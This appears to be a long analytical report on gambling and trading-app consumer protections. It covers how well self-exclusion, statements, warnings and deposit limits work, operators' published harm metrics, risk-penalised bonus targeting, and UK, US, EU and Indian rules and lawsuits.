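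Even tools meant to block gambling completely can fail. Someone who blocks gambling on her bank card can still withdraw cash and spend it in a betting shop. In shops and casinos, self-exclusion depends on staff recognizing people, which is hard when the place is busy or the person signed up at another branch.

The number of self-exclusions is also hard to interpret as a measure of welfare, because it can rise when more customers are in trouble or when the company makes the option easier to find. A count of time-outs leaves out what the company does afterward. The break ProPublica's reporter took from DraftKings would count as one use of a safety tool, although his host gave him betting credits soon after it ended.

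### Activity statements and personal feedback

An activity statement is a regular summary of what a customer has staked, won and lost. In a randomized trial by Collerton and colleagues, more than 5,400 people gambled on a simulated site, and some received one of four versions of a monthly statement. People who got no statement bet an average of £3.00 per round. Those who got one bet 2–7% less, with averages from £2.79 to £2.95 depending on the version, and two of these differences were statistically significant. Statements also helped people remember how much they had bet, and 90% of participants wanted operators to introduce them.

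This is good evidence that a statement can reduce betting in an experiment, but the effect is small and may not hold for real accounts. Brown, Grasley and Guido found that seeing past results did not improve real bettors' forecasts on average. Collerton and colleagues themselves warn that a drop in betting is not enough to show a drop in harm.

Personal contact has had larger effects on real customers. Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2019) ran a randomized trial with about 3,000 of Norsk Tipping's highest-spending customers. The company phoned one group about their spending, sent a second group a letter with similar information and did not contact the third. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses fell by about 29% after a call, 15% after a letter and 3% with no contact.

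This is the strongest evidence here that a protective measure can reduce actual gambling losses. The measure is also a form of personalization, since the company used its records to decide whom to call and what to tell them. Phone calls cost more than app messages, but a company that can afford VIP hosts for its heaviest customers can also afford to call them about their losses. But the trial took place at a state-owned company and did not track what customers lost elsewhere. A host whose pay depends on a customer's betting might make the same call less effectively.

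### Safer-gambling messages

Most safety messages don't draw on a customer's own account. *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial* (Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues, 2025) tested three such messages on 4,532 British gamblers who bet hypothetical money on a mock gambling site. One message was adapted from a real operator's website. The other two used a rollercoaster analogy to present safety tools as normal for everyone, and one of these also asked people to reflect on their own gambling.

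On average, 21.1% of people who saw no message said they were likely to take various protective steps in the next three months. The rollercoaster messages raised this to about 24.5%. The operator's message had a similar effect, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

The increase came mainly from people who didn't have a problem. Among those who scored zero on a short version of the PGSI, intentions rose from 13.4% to 20.6% with the plain rollercoaster message and 18.5% with the reflective one. Among those who scored one or more, intentions started at 32.7% and did not change significantly with any message. Bokobza and colleagues suggest that these people may need more tailored support.

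The messages also put some people off playing. Judging by the numbers in each group, about 8% of people who saw no message left the site without choosing a game, compared with 14–17% of those who saw one. Among people who did choose a game, no message significantly changed the amount they staked. These results may not apply to a real site, where customers arrive wanting to gamble and see promotions next to the warnings.

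What people say they will do can differ greatly from what they do. In the group that saw no message, 37.2% said they were likely to set a deposit or spending limit within three months. In the Danske Bank trial, about 1% of customers set up a tool in 11 weeks. The trials involved different people and different tools, so the gap doesn't show exactly how many people fail to follow through, but it is too wide for a company to treat stated intentions as a substitute for actual use.

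Telling people how much a game costs on average may work better than general advice. Collerton and colleagues describe an experiment that replaced the usual "return to player" percentage on a slot game with the average loss, £7 for every £100 bet. The share of people who chose to play fell from 75% to 68%. The share who answered every question about the odds correctly rose only slightly, from 11% to 14%.

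Some safety messages may be counterproductive. In *Not always as advertised*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues showed 2,741 online gamblers a 30-second television ad and measured their urge to gamble before and after. Operators' safer-gambling ads increased the urge relative to ads for ordinary products such as furniture and coffee. A charity's ads with personal accounts of gambling harm reduced it. The researchers had suspected that an operator's branding could trigger cravings, but the experiment didn't isolate branding from the rest of the ad. It also didn't measure betting, so we don't know whether anyone gambled more as a result.

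### Why take-up is a poor measure of welfare

The trials give very different answers depending on what the researchers measured.

| Tool | Setting | Effect on money | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call about spending | Real accounts | Expected losses down 29%, against 3% with no contact | |
| Letter about spending | Real accounts | Expected losses down 15%, against 3% with no contact | |
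| Prompt to set a deposit limit | Real accounts | No significant change in net loss | More limits set |
| No high suggested limits | Real accounts | Unknown | Limits 45% lower |
| Bank app message | Real accounts | No significant change in deposits | No significant change in tool use |
| Activity statement | Simulated gambling | Bets 2–7% lower | Better recall of spending |
| Message on a gambling site | Hypothetical money | No significant change in stake size | Stronger intentions, more people leaving |

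Suppose an operator with 10,000 customers doubles the share who have a deposit limit, from 8% to 16%. Of the 800 people who set new limits, 700 choose amounts higher than they would have deposited anyway. The other 100 each deposit £50 less a month with the operator, but move half of that to another company. The operator can truthfully report that use of deposit limits has doubled, but its customers' total gambling deposits across all companies have fallen by £2,500 a month, or 25p per customer.

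A company may also have high take-up of its safety tools because more of its customers have gambling problems. In the message trial, people with some sign of a gambling problem were more than twice as likely as others to say they would take protective steps. Because tool users differ from other customers to begin with, we learn little about the tools' effects by comparing the two groups. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a survey in which 80% of tool users said they had cut back, but people often set a limit because they have already decided to spend less.

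Clicks are an even weaker measure. The reflective message got more clicks than the operator's message but did not significantly reduce stakes. A company can test whether its limits work by counting how many blocked a deposit in the past month, then checking whether the customers whose deposits were blocked lost less over the following months, including at other companies.

Since June 2026, British operators have had to offer a limit based only on the money a customer pays in, and only this kind may be called a "deposit limit". The rule makes limits easier to understand and compare, but it doesn't ensure that customers set them low enough to make a difference.

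### Limits and tests in trading apps

Brokers have similar tools, though most have a different purpose. A stop-loss order, for example, sells an investment if its price falls to a level the customer has chosen. It limits the loss on one position, but the customer can use the remaining money to open another.

British and European rules require two protections for retail clients who trade CFDs. A broker must start closing a client's positions when the money in the account falls to half the margin required to hold them, and the client can't lose more than the account contains. Suppose a client uses her whole $500 balance as margin for a $10,000 position in a share index. If the index falls by 2.5%, she has lost $250 and the broker must close the position. The rules prevent her from owing the broker money, but she can deposit another $500 the same afternoon. They don't require a monthly loss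 limit, which would stop her.

Brokers in Britain and the European Union must also give retail clients an appropriateness test before selling them CFDs. The test covers knowledge and experience, so a client can pass it while trading with money she needs for rent. A high pass rate could mean that clients understand the product, that the questions are too easy or that people retake the test until they pass.

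American brokers have to approve customers individually before they can trade options. In 2021 FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, ordered Robinhood to pay about $70 million over a range of failures. Robinhood had relied on automated approvals with little human oversight, and had approved some customers who didn't meet its own criteria for trading options. Counting approved customers would not have revealed this.

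No published trial appears to have tested a monthly loss limit in a trading app. Copying the betting version unchanged could harm long-term investors by making them sell index funds after a market fall. A broker could avoid this by applying the limit only to options, CFDs and event contracts, and by blocking new positions without selling existing ones. It could then test the limit by offering it to a random group of customers and comparing their total losses, including losses at other brokers, with those of customers who weren't offered it.

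## Judging a company by its published figures

Outsiders can't see a company's risk scores or its customers' deposit limits, so they often judge it by one figure for the whole business. A betting company can publish the share of its revenue from high-risk customers. European brokers have to display the share of retail accounts that lose money on CFDs. Survey firms score customer satisfaction. Each figure depends on a decision about what to count, which the company itself sometimes makes.

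### Kindred's aim of zero

In February 2021 Kindred, then the owner of the betting sites Unibet and 32Red, began publishing the share of its revenue that came from high-risk customers. It was the first operator to do so, according to The Fintech Times' *Kindred Becomes First Gambling Operator to Report Revenue Derived From 'High-Risk' Players*, and it aimed to cut the share to zero by 2023. Revenue counted as high-risk if it came from customers whose accounts Kindred had closed for addiction, who had excluded themselves for six months or more, or whom its detection system rated "high risk".

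Kindred Group told a British parliamentary committee in February 2023 that the system combines a behavior score, based on the psychiatric criteria for gambling disorder, with information about the customer's finances, betting patterns, age and location. The system then puts each customer in one of four categories, from no risk to high risk.

The table gives the high-risk share for each quarter, using Kindred's corrected figures where it revised them.

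| Year | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | | | 4.3% |
| 2021 | 3.9% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 2022 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| 2023 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

The share of Kindred's revenue that came from harmful gambling fell by more than a third in four years, but almost all of the fall came at the beginning and end of that period. The share was 3.3% in early 2022 and still 3.2% in the third quarter of 2024. Kindred Group's *Kindred's revenue from harmful gambling 3.3 per cent in the third quarter* (2021) gave the end of 2023 as the deadline for reaching zero. The share in the last quarter of 2023 was 3.1%. Kindred Group's *Kindred's Journey Towards Zero* (2024) still gave zero as the ambition, but without a date.

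Kindred deserves some credit for publishing figures that showed it missing its own target, but its control over the data behind them is a bigger problem than the missed deadline. The company told the parliamentary committee that the share of its revenue from harmful gambling had dropped from 3.8% to 3.3% in the last quarter of 2022, and Kindred Group's *Kindred's revenue from harmful gambling decreased to 3.0 per cent* (2023) announced a further fall. Kindred Group's *Kindred reports on revenue from harmful gambling in the second quarter 2023* (2023) raised those two figures to 3.5% and 3.3% because of an error in the company's data on self-excluded customers. The company also warned that changes to its monitoring could affect comparisons over time, and said it would not restate older figures.

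A company can lower the share of its revenue that comes from high-risk customers without helping anyone. It can rate fewer customers as high-risk or earn more from everyone else. If high-risk customers keep losing the same amount while total revenue grows by 25%, a share of 4% falls to 3.2%.

A company can also lower its share of revenue from high-risk customers by leaving a market. In *Kindred's Journey Towards Zero shows encouraging decline in high-risk revenue* (2025), Kindred Group attributes its drop to 2.7% partly to stricter measures and partly to leaving countries where it had no local license. Suppose a company earns 90% of its revenue in licensed markets, where 2.7% of it comes from high-risk customers, and 10% in other markets, where 7.7% does. Its overall share is 3.2%. If it leaves the other markets, the share drops to 2.7%, although nothing has changed for the customers who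 remain. Customers in the markets it left may move to another unlicensed site.

Kindred also counted revenue from customers who self-excluded as harmful. Catania and Griffiths' study of Unibet suggests that many of these customers may not have a gambling problem, so some of that revenue may have been harmless. And because shorter breaks don't count, staff have a reason to steer a customer toward three months instead of six, unless the system has already flagged her.

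Kindred also reported an "improvement effect", the share of detected customers whose behavior improved after the company intervened. It rose from 75.7% at the end of 2020 to 92.2% at the end of 2024. But people who are flagged when they are gambling unusually heavily will tend to gamble less afterward, whether or not anyone contacts them. The Norwegian trial of phone calls about spending accounted for this by leaving one group of customers uncontacted for comparison. Kindred's figure has no such comparison, and it doesn't show how much less the customers lost. In the third quarter of 2021, the improvement effect dropped from 76.9% to 64.9%, in the same quarter that the high-risk share fell the most.

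Kindred also told the committee that customers without bonuses can be more prone to harm than customers with them. This may be true even if bonuses are unsafe. If an operator withholds bonuses from customers it has flagged as at risk, that policy places more high-risk customers in the group without bonuses.

The French lottery company FDJ, now called FDJ United, bought Kindred in October 2024. In June 2025, FDJ United (2025) promised to keep reducing the share of revenue from high-risk players and to announce new targets in early 2026. FDJ United's *2025 Integrated Report* (2026) repeats the promise in a list of targets and commitments that gives numbers for profit margin, dividends and social spending, but not for high-risk revenue. Kindred's last quarterly figure appears to be the 2.7% for late 2024. The group is introducing a different detection system on its online betting sites, so new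 figures may not be comparable with the old ones.

### Why independent estimates are higher

Kindred used its figure of about 3% to answer the claim that gambling companies depend on problem gamblers. Independent estimates are much higher. The review *Gambling consumption and harm* found six studies of how concentrated gambling spending is, and in all of them people with moderate or severe problems accounted for a large part of it. In one, by Grönroos and colleagues, people with gambling problems were 2.8% of gamblers but accounted for 18.8% of spending. The French gambling regulator, the ANJ, estimates that high-risk players supply about €1.2 billion a year, or 60% of online gambling revenue, according to SBC News' *ANJ steps up gambling harm prevention* (2026).

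These estimates differ partly because no single source has reliable data on both spending and gambling problems. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* points out that account records show exactly what people spend but don't clearly show who has a gambling problem. Researchers therefore use surveys that ask about both. But people misremember or hide what they spend, and if those with gambling problems understate it more than others do, a figure like 18.8% is too low.

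Kindred's figure is low because it includes only customers the company has flagged. If its customers resembled the people Grönroos and colleagues studied, and everyone it flagged had a gambling problem, 3.3% of revenue would cover only about a sixth of what problem gamblers spent, and the rest would count as safe. Kindred also told the committee that 97% of its customers "always gamble safely and responsibly". That treats everyone the system missed as safe, and it seems to confuse a share of revenue with a share of customers.

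The French estimate could be too high. In Grönroos and colleagues' study, the 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most accounted for half of all spending, but only 29% of them had a gambling problem. If the ANJ classifies players largely by how much they spend, the high-risk group will almost automatically account for a large share of revenue, and some of that money will come from people who are just rich or keen.

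French operators identified 89,000 excessive gamblers in 2025, up from 31,000 in 2024. The ANJ still thought this was too few for the size of their customer base and asked them to find more. Better detection would increase a figure like Kindred's even if nobody's gambling changed. A company that has promised investors a falling share therefore has a reason to search less thoroughly for excessive gamblers.

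One solution is for the regulator to classify gamblers itself. In May 2026 the French regulator, ANJ, adopted its own formula, set out in *Algorithme d'identification des joueurs excessifs ou pathologiques* (2026), so that it can judge operators' efforts by a common standard. The formula can still misclassify individuals, but a company can't improve its result by raising its own threshold.

Another solution is to link PGSI answers from a random sample of customers to their account records, as developers of risk models do, and add up the revenue from those who score 8 or more. The sample would have to be large because a few very heavy losers could change the result. An outside body should follow up with customers who don't reply.

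### The share of CFD accounts that lose money

Since August 2018, brokers in the European Union have had to tell customers what percentage of their retail accounts lose money on CFDs. Britain has kept the requirement. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) set the formula. An account counts as losing if its gains and losses over twelve months, including those on open positions, total less than zero after costs. Brokers repeat the calculation every three months and leave out accounts that held no CFDs during those twelve months.

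A broker can influence which accounts it has to include in its published loss figure, though it can't choose its own definition of a losing account. The figure covers only retail clients, so when someone who loses heavily qualifies as a professional client and switches, her account drops out of the calculation. She also gives up the protection of the leverage limits.

ESMA introduced those limits together with the warning. They range from 30 to 1 for major currency pairs to 2 to 1 for cryptocurrencies, with major share indices at 20 to 1. When it announced the rules in March 2018, ESMA cited studies by national regulators in which 74–89% of retail accounts lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per client. Brokers' warnings since then have mostly shown that about 60% to 85% of accounts lose money.

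The displayed percentage of losing accounts is poor evidence that the leverage limits failed, because it could stay the same even if they worked very well. Suppose a limit makes every customer take positions a tenth as large. Gains, losses and trading costs all shrink to about a tenth, so an account that would have lost €5,000 loses about €500. Total losses fall by about 90%, but the same accounts lose money, so the percentage doesn't change. In practice it might improve a little, since the broker is less likely to close a customer's positions before the price recovers if the customer has less leverage.

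In *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?*, Heimer and Simsek (2019) measured how much money traders lost rather than how many accounts lost money. They compared traders affected by a 2010 American limit on leverage in retail currency trading with traders who were not affected. Trading volume fell by 23%, and the losses of traders who had used high leverage fell by 40%. This is fairly strong evidence that leverage limits can reduce losses, although the American limit was looser than the European ones.

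It is harder to tell whether the warning itself protects anyone. It took effect on the same day as the leverage limits, so comparing trading before and after that day can't separate their effects. A customer who reads that 76% of accounts lose money may also assume she will be among the other 24%, much as the bettors in Brown, Grasley and Guido's experiment stayed optimistic despite their past losses.

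A regulator could test the warning by having brokers show a random half of new customers the standard wording and the other half the average loss in euros, then comparing how much each group deposits and loses. In the British slot game experiment, stating the average loss in pounds made people somewhat less likely to play. Customers would also learn more about their risk from the average loss than from a percentage in which a €5 loss and a €50,000 loss count equally.

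### India's losses in derivatives

India's markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), publishes the share of traders who lose money on equity derivatives (futures and options on shares and share indices) and how much they lose. In September 2024 it reported that 93% of individual traders had lost money over the previous three financial years, with losses totaling more than 1.8 trillion rupees. SEBI calculates these figures itself, so brokers can't choose which customers to count.

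From November 2024, SEBI restricted the market in stages. It allowed each exchange to offer weekly options on only one share index, and it raised the minimum value of a new index contract to 1.5 million rupees. These changes made it harder to place small, frequent bets on how an index would move over the next few days.

The share of traders who lose money can stay almost the same while their total losses rise sharply. In July 2025, SEBI reported that 91% of individual traders had lost money in the year to March 2025, almost the same share as a year earlier, but that their combined net losses had risen by 41%, to about 1.06 trillion rupees (roughly $12 billion).

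The restrictions applied for little more than four months of that year, so the increase doesn't show that they backfired. SEBI also found that 20% fewer individuals traded derivatives between December 2024 and May 2025 than in the same months a year before. If 91% of the remaining traders lose money, the percentage stays the same even though about a fifth fewer people are losing. The average loss per trader could rise if the larger contracts mainly drove out people who had been making small trades. To judge the restrictions, SEBI would need to compare total losses over a full year and check whether the people who left moved to something just as risky.

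### Satisfaction scores and bonuses

A company has less control over how its customers answer an outside survey. The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which began at the University of Michigan, emails randomly chosen customers of large companies and combines their answers about expectations, quality and value into a score from 0 to 100.

The customer satisfaction score for online betting and casino apps fell from 76 to 74 in a year, according to ACSI (2026). DraftKings fell from 78 to 74, BetMGM from 77 to 74 and FanDuel from 76 to 74. Customers rated the apps themselves higher for loading speed and variety of bets. ACSI attributes the drop mainly to smaller bonuses. Companies' promotional spending in comparable states had fallen by 20% by early 2026, and customers were paying closer to full price.

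This explanation is plausible, but two years of scores aren't enough to establish it. ACSI also reports that complaint handling got worse and that expectations rose faster than the apps improved. It doesn't compare how much each company cut its bonuses, and the score for Caesars went up. Bettors on the most heavily promoted sports were among the least satisfied, with scores of 76 for professional basketball and 77 for professional football, compared with 82 for car racing.

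If bonuses raise satisfaction, a company can get a higher satisfaction score for offers that increase losses. Suppose the casino in the uplift example sends its $8 bonus to both customers. Customer A comes out $5 ahead and Customer B ends up $32 behind, but both see a gift from the company, and B may blame her extra losses on bad luck. Both could then give the company a higher score. If it later stopped sending B bonuses, she would lose less money, but the company's score might fall.

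Lower satisfaction isn't evidence that customers are better off, either. If they get a smaller bonus on the same bets, their net loss is larger and they have good reason to be annoyed. They gain financially only if they also bet less. Total stakes at American sportsbooks fell in the first quarter of 2026, the first quarterly decline on record according to ACSI, but the survey doesn't show whether the dissatisfied customers bet less.

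Satisfaction was highest among people who used both a sportsbook and an online casino, at 78, compared with 75 for sportsbook users and 70 for casino users. People who use both products probably like gambling more to begin with, so the scores don't show that sports bettors would be happier if they also used an online casino. A company could still cite the scores as a reason to promote its casino to sports bettors.

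The survey also provides little information about the people a regulator worries about most. It covers customers' recent experiences, so someone who lost her savings and closed her account last year is unlikely to be in it. One rating covers how responsibly companies direct people to help with addiction, but none measures how much customers lost or whether they could afford it. Enjoyment and harm can coexist in the same group of customers. In its April 2026 poll, the Siena Research Institute found that 92% of bettors gave fun and excitement as a reason for betting, while reports of negative outcomes had risen slightly.

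Asking people how satisfied they are with their own gambling is more informative than asking how satisfied they are with the company, and the answers helped Heirene and colleagues' model identify people with gambling problems. A betting company could ask a random sample of customers both questions after each major promotion. If customers who received the promotion were happier with the company but less happy with their gambling than customers who didn't, the company would have good reason to stop sending it.

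## Changing what the system may optimize or send

A company whose offers do harm can change its targeting in three main ways. It can exclude customers with high risk scores, subtract an estimate of harm from the gain its model maximizes, or stop personalizing some offers. These changes can produce sharply different results even with the same customers and data.

### Exclusion, penalties and untargeted offers

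Suppose an online casino has two identical bonuses to give and three customers, Lee, Max and Nora. For each customer, the table shows the uplift model's estimate of the casino's gain from giving them a bonus, after costs, and the risk model's score.

| Customer | Casino's gain | Risk score | Gain minus $40 × risk | Gain minus $60 × risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | $3 | 0.05 | $1 | $0 |
| Max | $12 | 0.30 | $0 | −$6 |
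| Nora | $30 | 0.70 | $2 | −$12 |

If the casino considers only its gain, it sends the bonuses to Max and Nora, the two riskiest customers, and earns $42. If it excludes anyone with a score above 0.5, it sends them to Lee and Max and earns $15. The casino's gain is roughly the increase in its customers' net losses, so excluding the high scorers leaves the three customers about $27 better off in total.

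The last two columns show what happens if the casino subtracts a penalty for risk:

adjusted gain(x) = gain(x) − λ × risk(x)

Here λ is the dollar penalty the casino assigns to sending a bonus to someone who certainly has a gambling problem. When λ is $40, Nora still ranks first and Lee second. Max drops off the list, although he is much less likely than Nora to have a problem. When λ is $60, no bonus is worth sending, because the highest adjusted gain, Lee's, is zero.

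No value of λ sends the bonuses to Lee and Max. A customer stops qualifying for a bonus once λ exceeds the gain divided by the risk score, which is $40 for Max, about $43 for Nora and $60 for Lee. Nora is worth so much to the casino that any λ high enough to exclude her also excludes Max. A penalty that grows faster than the risk score can fix this. If the casino subtracts $80 times the square of the score, the adjusted gains are $2.80 for Lee, $4.80 for Max and −$9.20 for Nora, so the bonuses go to Lee and Max.

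A company can therefore truthfully say that its model accounts for harm even if the riskiest customer still ranks first for offers. An investigator should ask what share of offers goes to the riskiest tenth of customers with and without the harm penalty.

Exclusion works if the risk model ranks customers in roughly the right order, but a penalty also requires the scores to be accurate probabilities, because the casino multiplies them by an amount of money. Even with accurate scores, the formula penalizes a customer's overall risk rather than the harm that a bonus adds. A man who is in serious trouble but never opens his email has a high score, yet a bonus email does him no harm. The casino would ideally subtract only the added harm, but it could estimate that only with a large randomized test.

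Exclusion is the better choice for most operators for now, but its weak point is the cutoff. At 0.75, the casino in the example would exclude nobody, so someone outside the marketing department should set the cutoff.

The third option, choosing customers at random, needs no risk model. If the casino picks two of the three customers this way, it earns $30 on average, and Nora gets a bonus two-thirds of the time. The improvement for her is small only because there are nearly as many bonuses as customers. If a casino gives bonuses to 10% of its customers at random, someone like Nora gets one 10% of the time, whereas an uplift model would pick her almost every time. The casino can also exclude flagged customers and draw at random from the rest. It should apply the change to everything the system personalizes at once, because a model that can no longer choose who gets a bonus may target the same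 people with notifications.

### What each rule restricts

Few laws tell a company what its model may maximize. Most restrict the messages, the data or the terms of the offer.

| Rule or proposal | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British rule on strong indicators of harm | Marketing and new bonuses to flagged customers | In force |
| British marketing preferences | Calls, emails and texts about products a customer hasn't chosen | In force since May 2025 |
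| British bonus rules | Bonuses that span several products, and long wagering requirements | In force since January 2026 |
| Massachusetts data rules | Sportsbooks' use of inactivity, predicted income and some AI | In force |
| US SAFE Bet Act | Sportsbooks' use of AI to track bets and tailor offers | Bill, not passed |
| British Consumer Duty | Foreseeable harm to customers of financial firms | In force since July 2023 |
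| SEC proposal on predictive data analytics | Brokers' models that put the firm's interests first | Withdrawn in June 2025 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Manipulative design and unfair personalization | Planned |

### British rules on marketing and bonuses

Since 2023, Britain has required online operators to exclude customers from marketing and new bonuses once they show strong indicators of harm. But each operator defines those indicators in its own procedures, so it can choose a cutoff that catches very few people.

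A newer rule, the Gambling Commission's *Direct marketing preferences*, lets customers choose marketing by product (betting, casino and bingo) and by channel (phone calls, emails and texts). Customers must opt in to each separately, and every box starts out unticked. A sports bettor can accept emails about football and refuse all marketing about slots.

The Gambling Commission separated the products because of evidence on cross-selling, which is marketing that leads customers to a second kind of gambling. Its *Summer 2023 consultation* describes interviews by the research firm Yonder. People who took up a second product because of an offer usually set aside additional money for it instead of using their existing gambling budget, and they often kept using the product after the offers ended. Their total losses could therefore rise even though each budget looks modest. Interviews can't show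 how common this is, and the Commission calls the research "not definitive".

The first of the rule's three gaps is push notifications, which the Commission left out because customers can switch them off on their phones. An operator can therefore move its targeting from texts to notifications. The Australian opt-out trial also covered notifications, so its results may overstate what the British rule can achieve.

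The rule also leaves a gap for lapsed customers. The Commission originally planned to stop operators from marketing to anyone who had not set the new preferences, but it dropped the requirement after operators objected that they would lose contact with occasional customers. Instead, customers must set their preferences at their first login after May 1, 2025, before they can gamble again, and until then operators can rely on existing consent. Someone who quit in early 2025 and never logged in again could therefore keep getting marketing. Some respondents wanted marketing to stop after a long period without gambling, but the final rule contains no such limit.

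The rule doesn't affect how operators choose among customers who opt in. Keystone Law's *Direct marketing changes for remote gambling operators* points out that bonuses need no separate consent. If Nora has agreed to casino emails, the casino can still rank her first.

Some respondents to the consultation also objected that customers who would have refused all marketing might keep some of it if given finer choices. This is plausible, and it would be easy to check by comparing how many customers refused all marketing before and after the rule.

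Two further rules, which took effect on January 19, 2026, restrict the offers themselves. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling promotions to be safer and simpler* (2025) announced a ban on bonuses that require customers to use two or more types of gambling, such as a free bet earned by playing slots. It also limited wagering requirements, the number of times a customer must stake a bonus before withdrawing any winnings, to ten.

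The cap can turn a bonus that costs a customer money on average into one that leaves her ahead. The Commission gives the example of a £10 bonus that a customer has to stake 50 times, which means £500 of bets. On a slot game that keeps 4% of stakes, those bets cost £20 on average, twice the value of the bonus, if the customer adds her own money to finish. Under the cap of ten times, she stakes £100 and loses £4 on average, which leaves her £6 ahead. The operator now earns less from each bonus and may send fewer.

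The case for the ban on mixed bonuses is weaker. The Commission's evidence is that people who gamble on several products are at higher risk, but gambling problems may lead people to try more products. Even under the ban, an operator can send a sports bettor a bonus for slots alone if she has opted in to casino marketing.

The National Centre for Social Research is evaluating several recent reforms, including the marketing rule, using interviews, surveys and data from several operators. The evaluation also covers bonuses, according to a minister's answer in the House of Lords (Twycross, 2026). Sutcliffe (2026) wrote in *Evaluation update* that a report would appear by the end of 2026 but would not be a definitive verdict on the reforms. No results appear to have come out by early December.

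Each rule took effect for everyone at once, which makes its effect hard for the evaluators to isolate. People who log in most often set their preferences first, so comparing early and late choosers would mix the effect of the rule with the habits of heavy gamblers. The Commission could have avoided this by having operators ask a random half of their customers for their preferences in May and the other half in November.

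### American limits on AI in sportsbooks

The SAFE Bet Act would bar sportsbooks from using AI to track a person's bets, tailor offers to individuals or create products such as bets on the next play. It would require states to meet federal standards before they could allow sports betting. Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko reintroduced the bill in March 2025. Congress hasn't passed it, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current term ends in early January 2027. Illinois legislators introduced a bill with similar limits on AI in 2025 but did not pass it that year.

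A ban on tailored offers would stop the casino in the example from ranking its customers, with or without a penalty. But the SAFE Bet Act covers sports betting, whereas the DraftKings model that former employees described was used in the company's online casino. The effect would also depend heavily on the definition of AI, because an operator can pick out lapsed customers with a one-line rule and no machine learning. A ban on tracking bets also needs a clear exception for detecting harm, or it would forbid the risk models that operators use to decide whom not to market to.

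In 2023, Massachusetts adopted narrower rules. Sportsbooks there may not base promotions on how long a customer has been inactive, or on her predicted income or debts. They also may not use AI that they know, or should reasonably expect, to make the platform more addictive. The inactivity rule is the best of these because an inspector can check whether the model uses that input. The addictiveness rule is much harder to enforce, since an operator that never tests its offers for harm can say it had no reason to expect any. No one appears to have evaluated either rule, and the state's inquiry into DraftKings and other sportsbooks may be the first serious check on whether they comply.

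### Rules for brokers

Since July 2023, Britain's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing foreseeable harm, support customers in pursuing their financial objectives, and monitor the outcomes. The duty concerns results more than methods, so no one has to prove that a model is AI or that an alert is advice. A broker has to act if its own data show that a notification leads inexperienced customers into losing trades.

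The Duty's weakness is that it depends heavily on what the firm looks for and how the regulator interprets it. A broker could monitor complaints and never calculate whether its alerts increase customers' losses. The FCA's experiment on simulated apps gave it good reason to ask for such calculations. In 2025 the regulator reviewed trading apps and published observations for firms, but it did not ban any engagement features or require randomized tests. The Duty also gives customers no right to sue over a breach. No published study appears to measure the Duty's effect on trading or losses.

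The Securities and Exchange Commission came closest to regulating what a model maximizes. In July 2023 it proposed that brokers and investment advisers examine any technology they use to predict or guide investors' behavior. If using a model put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, not just disclose it. A broker that ranked alerts by its own expected revenue would have had to change the ranking or show that it didn't work against customers.

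Brokers objected that the definition was broad enough to include a spreadsheet, and that firms might drop useful tools to avoid the paperwork. The first point is fair, but the SEC could have narrowed the definition. Instead, under new leadership, it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. American brokers must still act in a customer's best interest when they make a recommendation, but it is often unclear whether an alert or a list of popular stocks counts as a recommendation.

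The European Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which is expected to deal with manipulative design, addictive features and personalization that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The Commission held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act is unlikely to apply to any app for some years.

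### Sky Betting and Gaming in the English courts

Customers have also tried to use existing law. The most important English case concerns Sky Betting and Gaming, now owned by Flutter, which also owns FanDuel. In 2021 The New York Times described records that a former customer had obtained. They showed that after he stopped gambling, profiling software labeled him a customer to "win back", and a model estimated how much he would be worth if he returned.

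In *RTM v Bonne Terre*, a former gambling addict whom the court calls RTM sued Bonne Terre over its conduct from 2017 to 2019. He argued that it had unlawfully used cookies, his personal data and targeted marketing, and that this led him to gamble and lose more. In January 2025 the High Court ruled in his favor on liability. It accepted that he had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but found that his gambling condition had impaired his ability to choose freely.

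The Court of Appeal overturned this in April 2026, ruling in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* that the test of consent is objective. A company has to show that the customer clearly indicated agreement, and that the indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and his vulnerability is irrelevant to consent. The company and the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, had suggested that it could matter whether the company knew the customer was a problem gambler, but the judges rejected even that.

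The appeal judges held that the High Court was wrong to treat the profiling as "necessarily unlawful" and was not entitled to find that the company had used cookies to send RTM personalized marketing. This doesn't establish that the profiling was lawful. The case has to return to the High Court, and there is now no finding that the company's marketing caused RTM's losses. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026) argues that the appeal judges' side remarks may have opened a different line of argument against companies.

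The ruling makes consent a weak protection for people like Nora. If she ticks a clearly worded box, her agreement can be valid even if the casino's own model gives her a score of 0.70. Protection has to come from rules on how the company uses what it knows, such as the British ban on marketing to customers with strong indicators of harm.

### American lawsuits over targeting

Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel in April 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1427* (2026), the city alleges that the companies used machine learning, personalized promotions and VIP programs to identify and exploit vulnerable bettors. In its *Complaint* (2025), the city seeks civil penalties and a court order against these practices under its ordinance on unfair and deceptive trade.

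No court has considered whether the allegations are true. In November 2025 a federal judge, Stephanie Gallagher, sent the case back to state court, reasoning that Maryland's courts should be the first to decide what "unfair" and "deceptive" mean in online gambling (The Daily Record, *Baltimore’s lawsuit against DraftKings sent back to state court*, 2025). FanDuel said it was confident that it complied with the law. Both companies appealed, and in March 2026 they urged the federal appeals court to return the case to federal court (Briseño, *DraftKings, FanDuel Seek Federal Court For Baltimore Suit*, 2026). The appeal appears to be undecided, so after 20 months the parties are still arguing over which court should hear the case.

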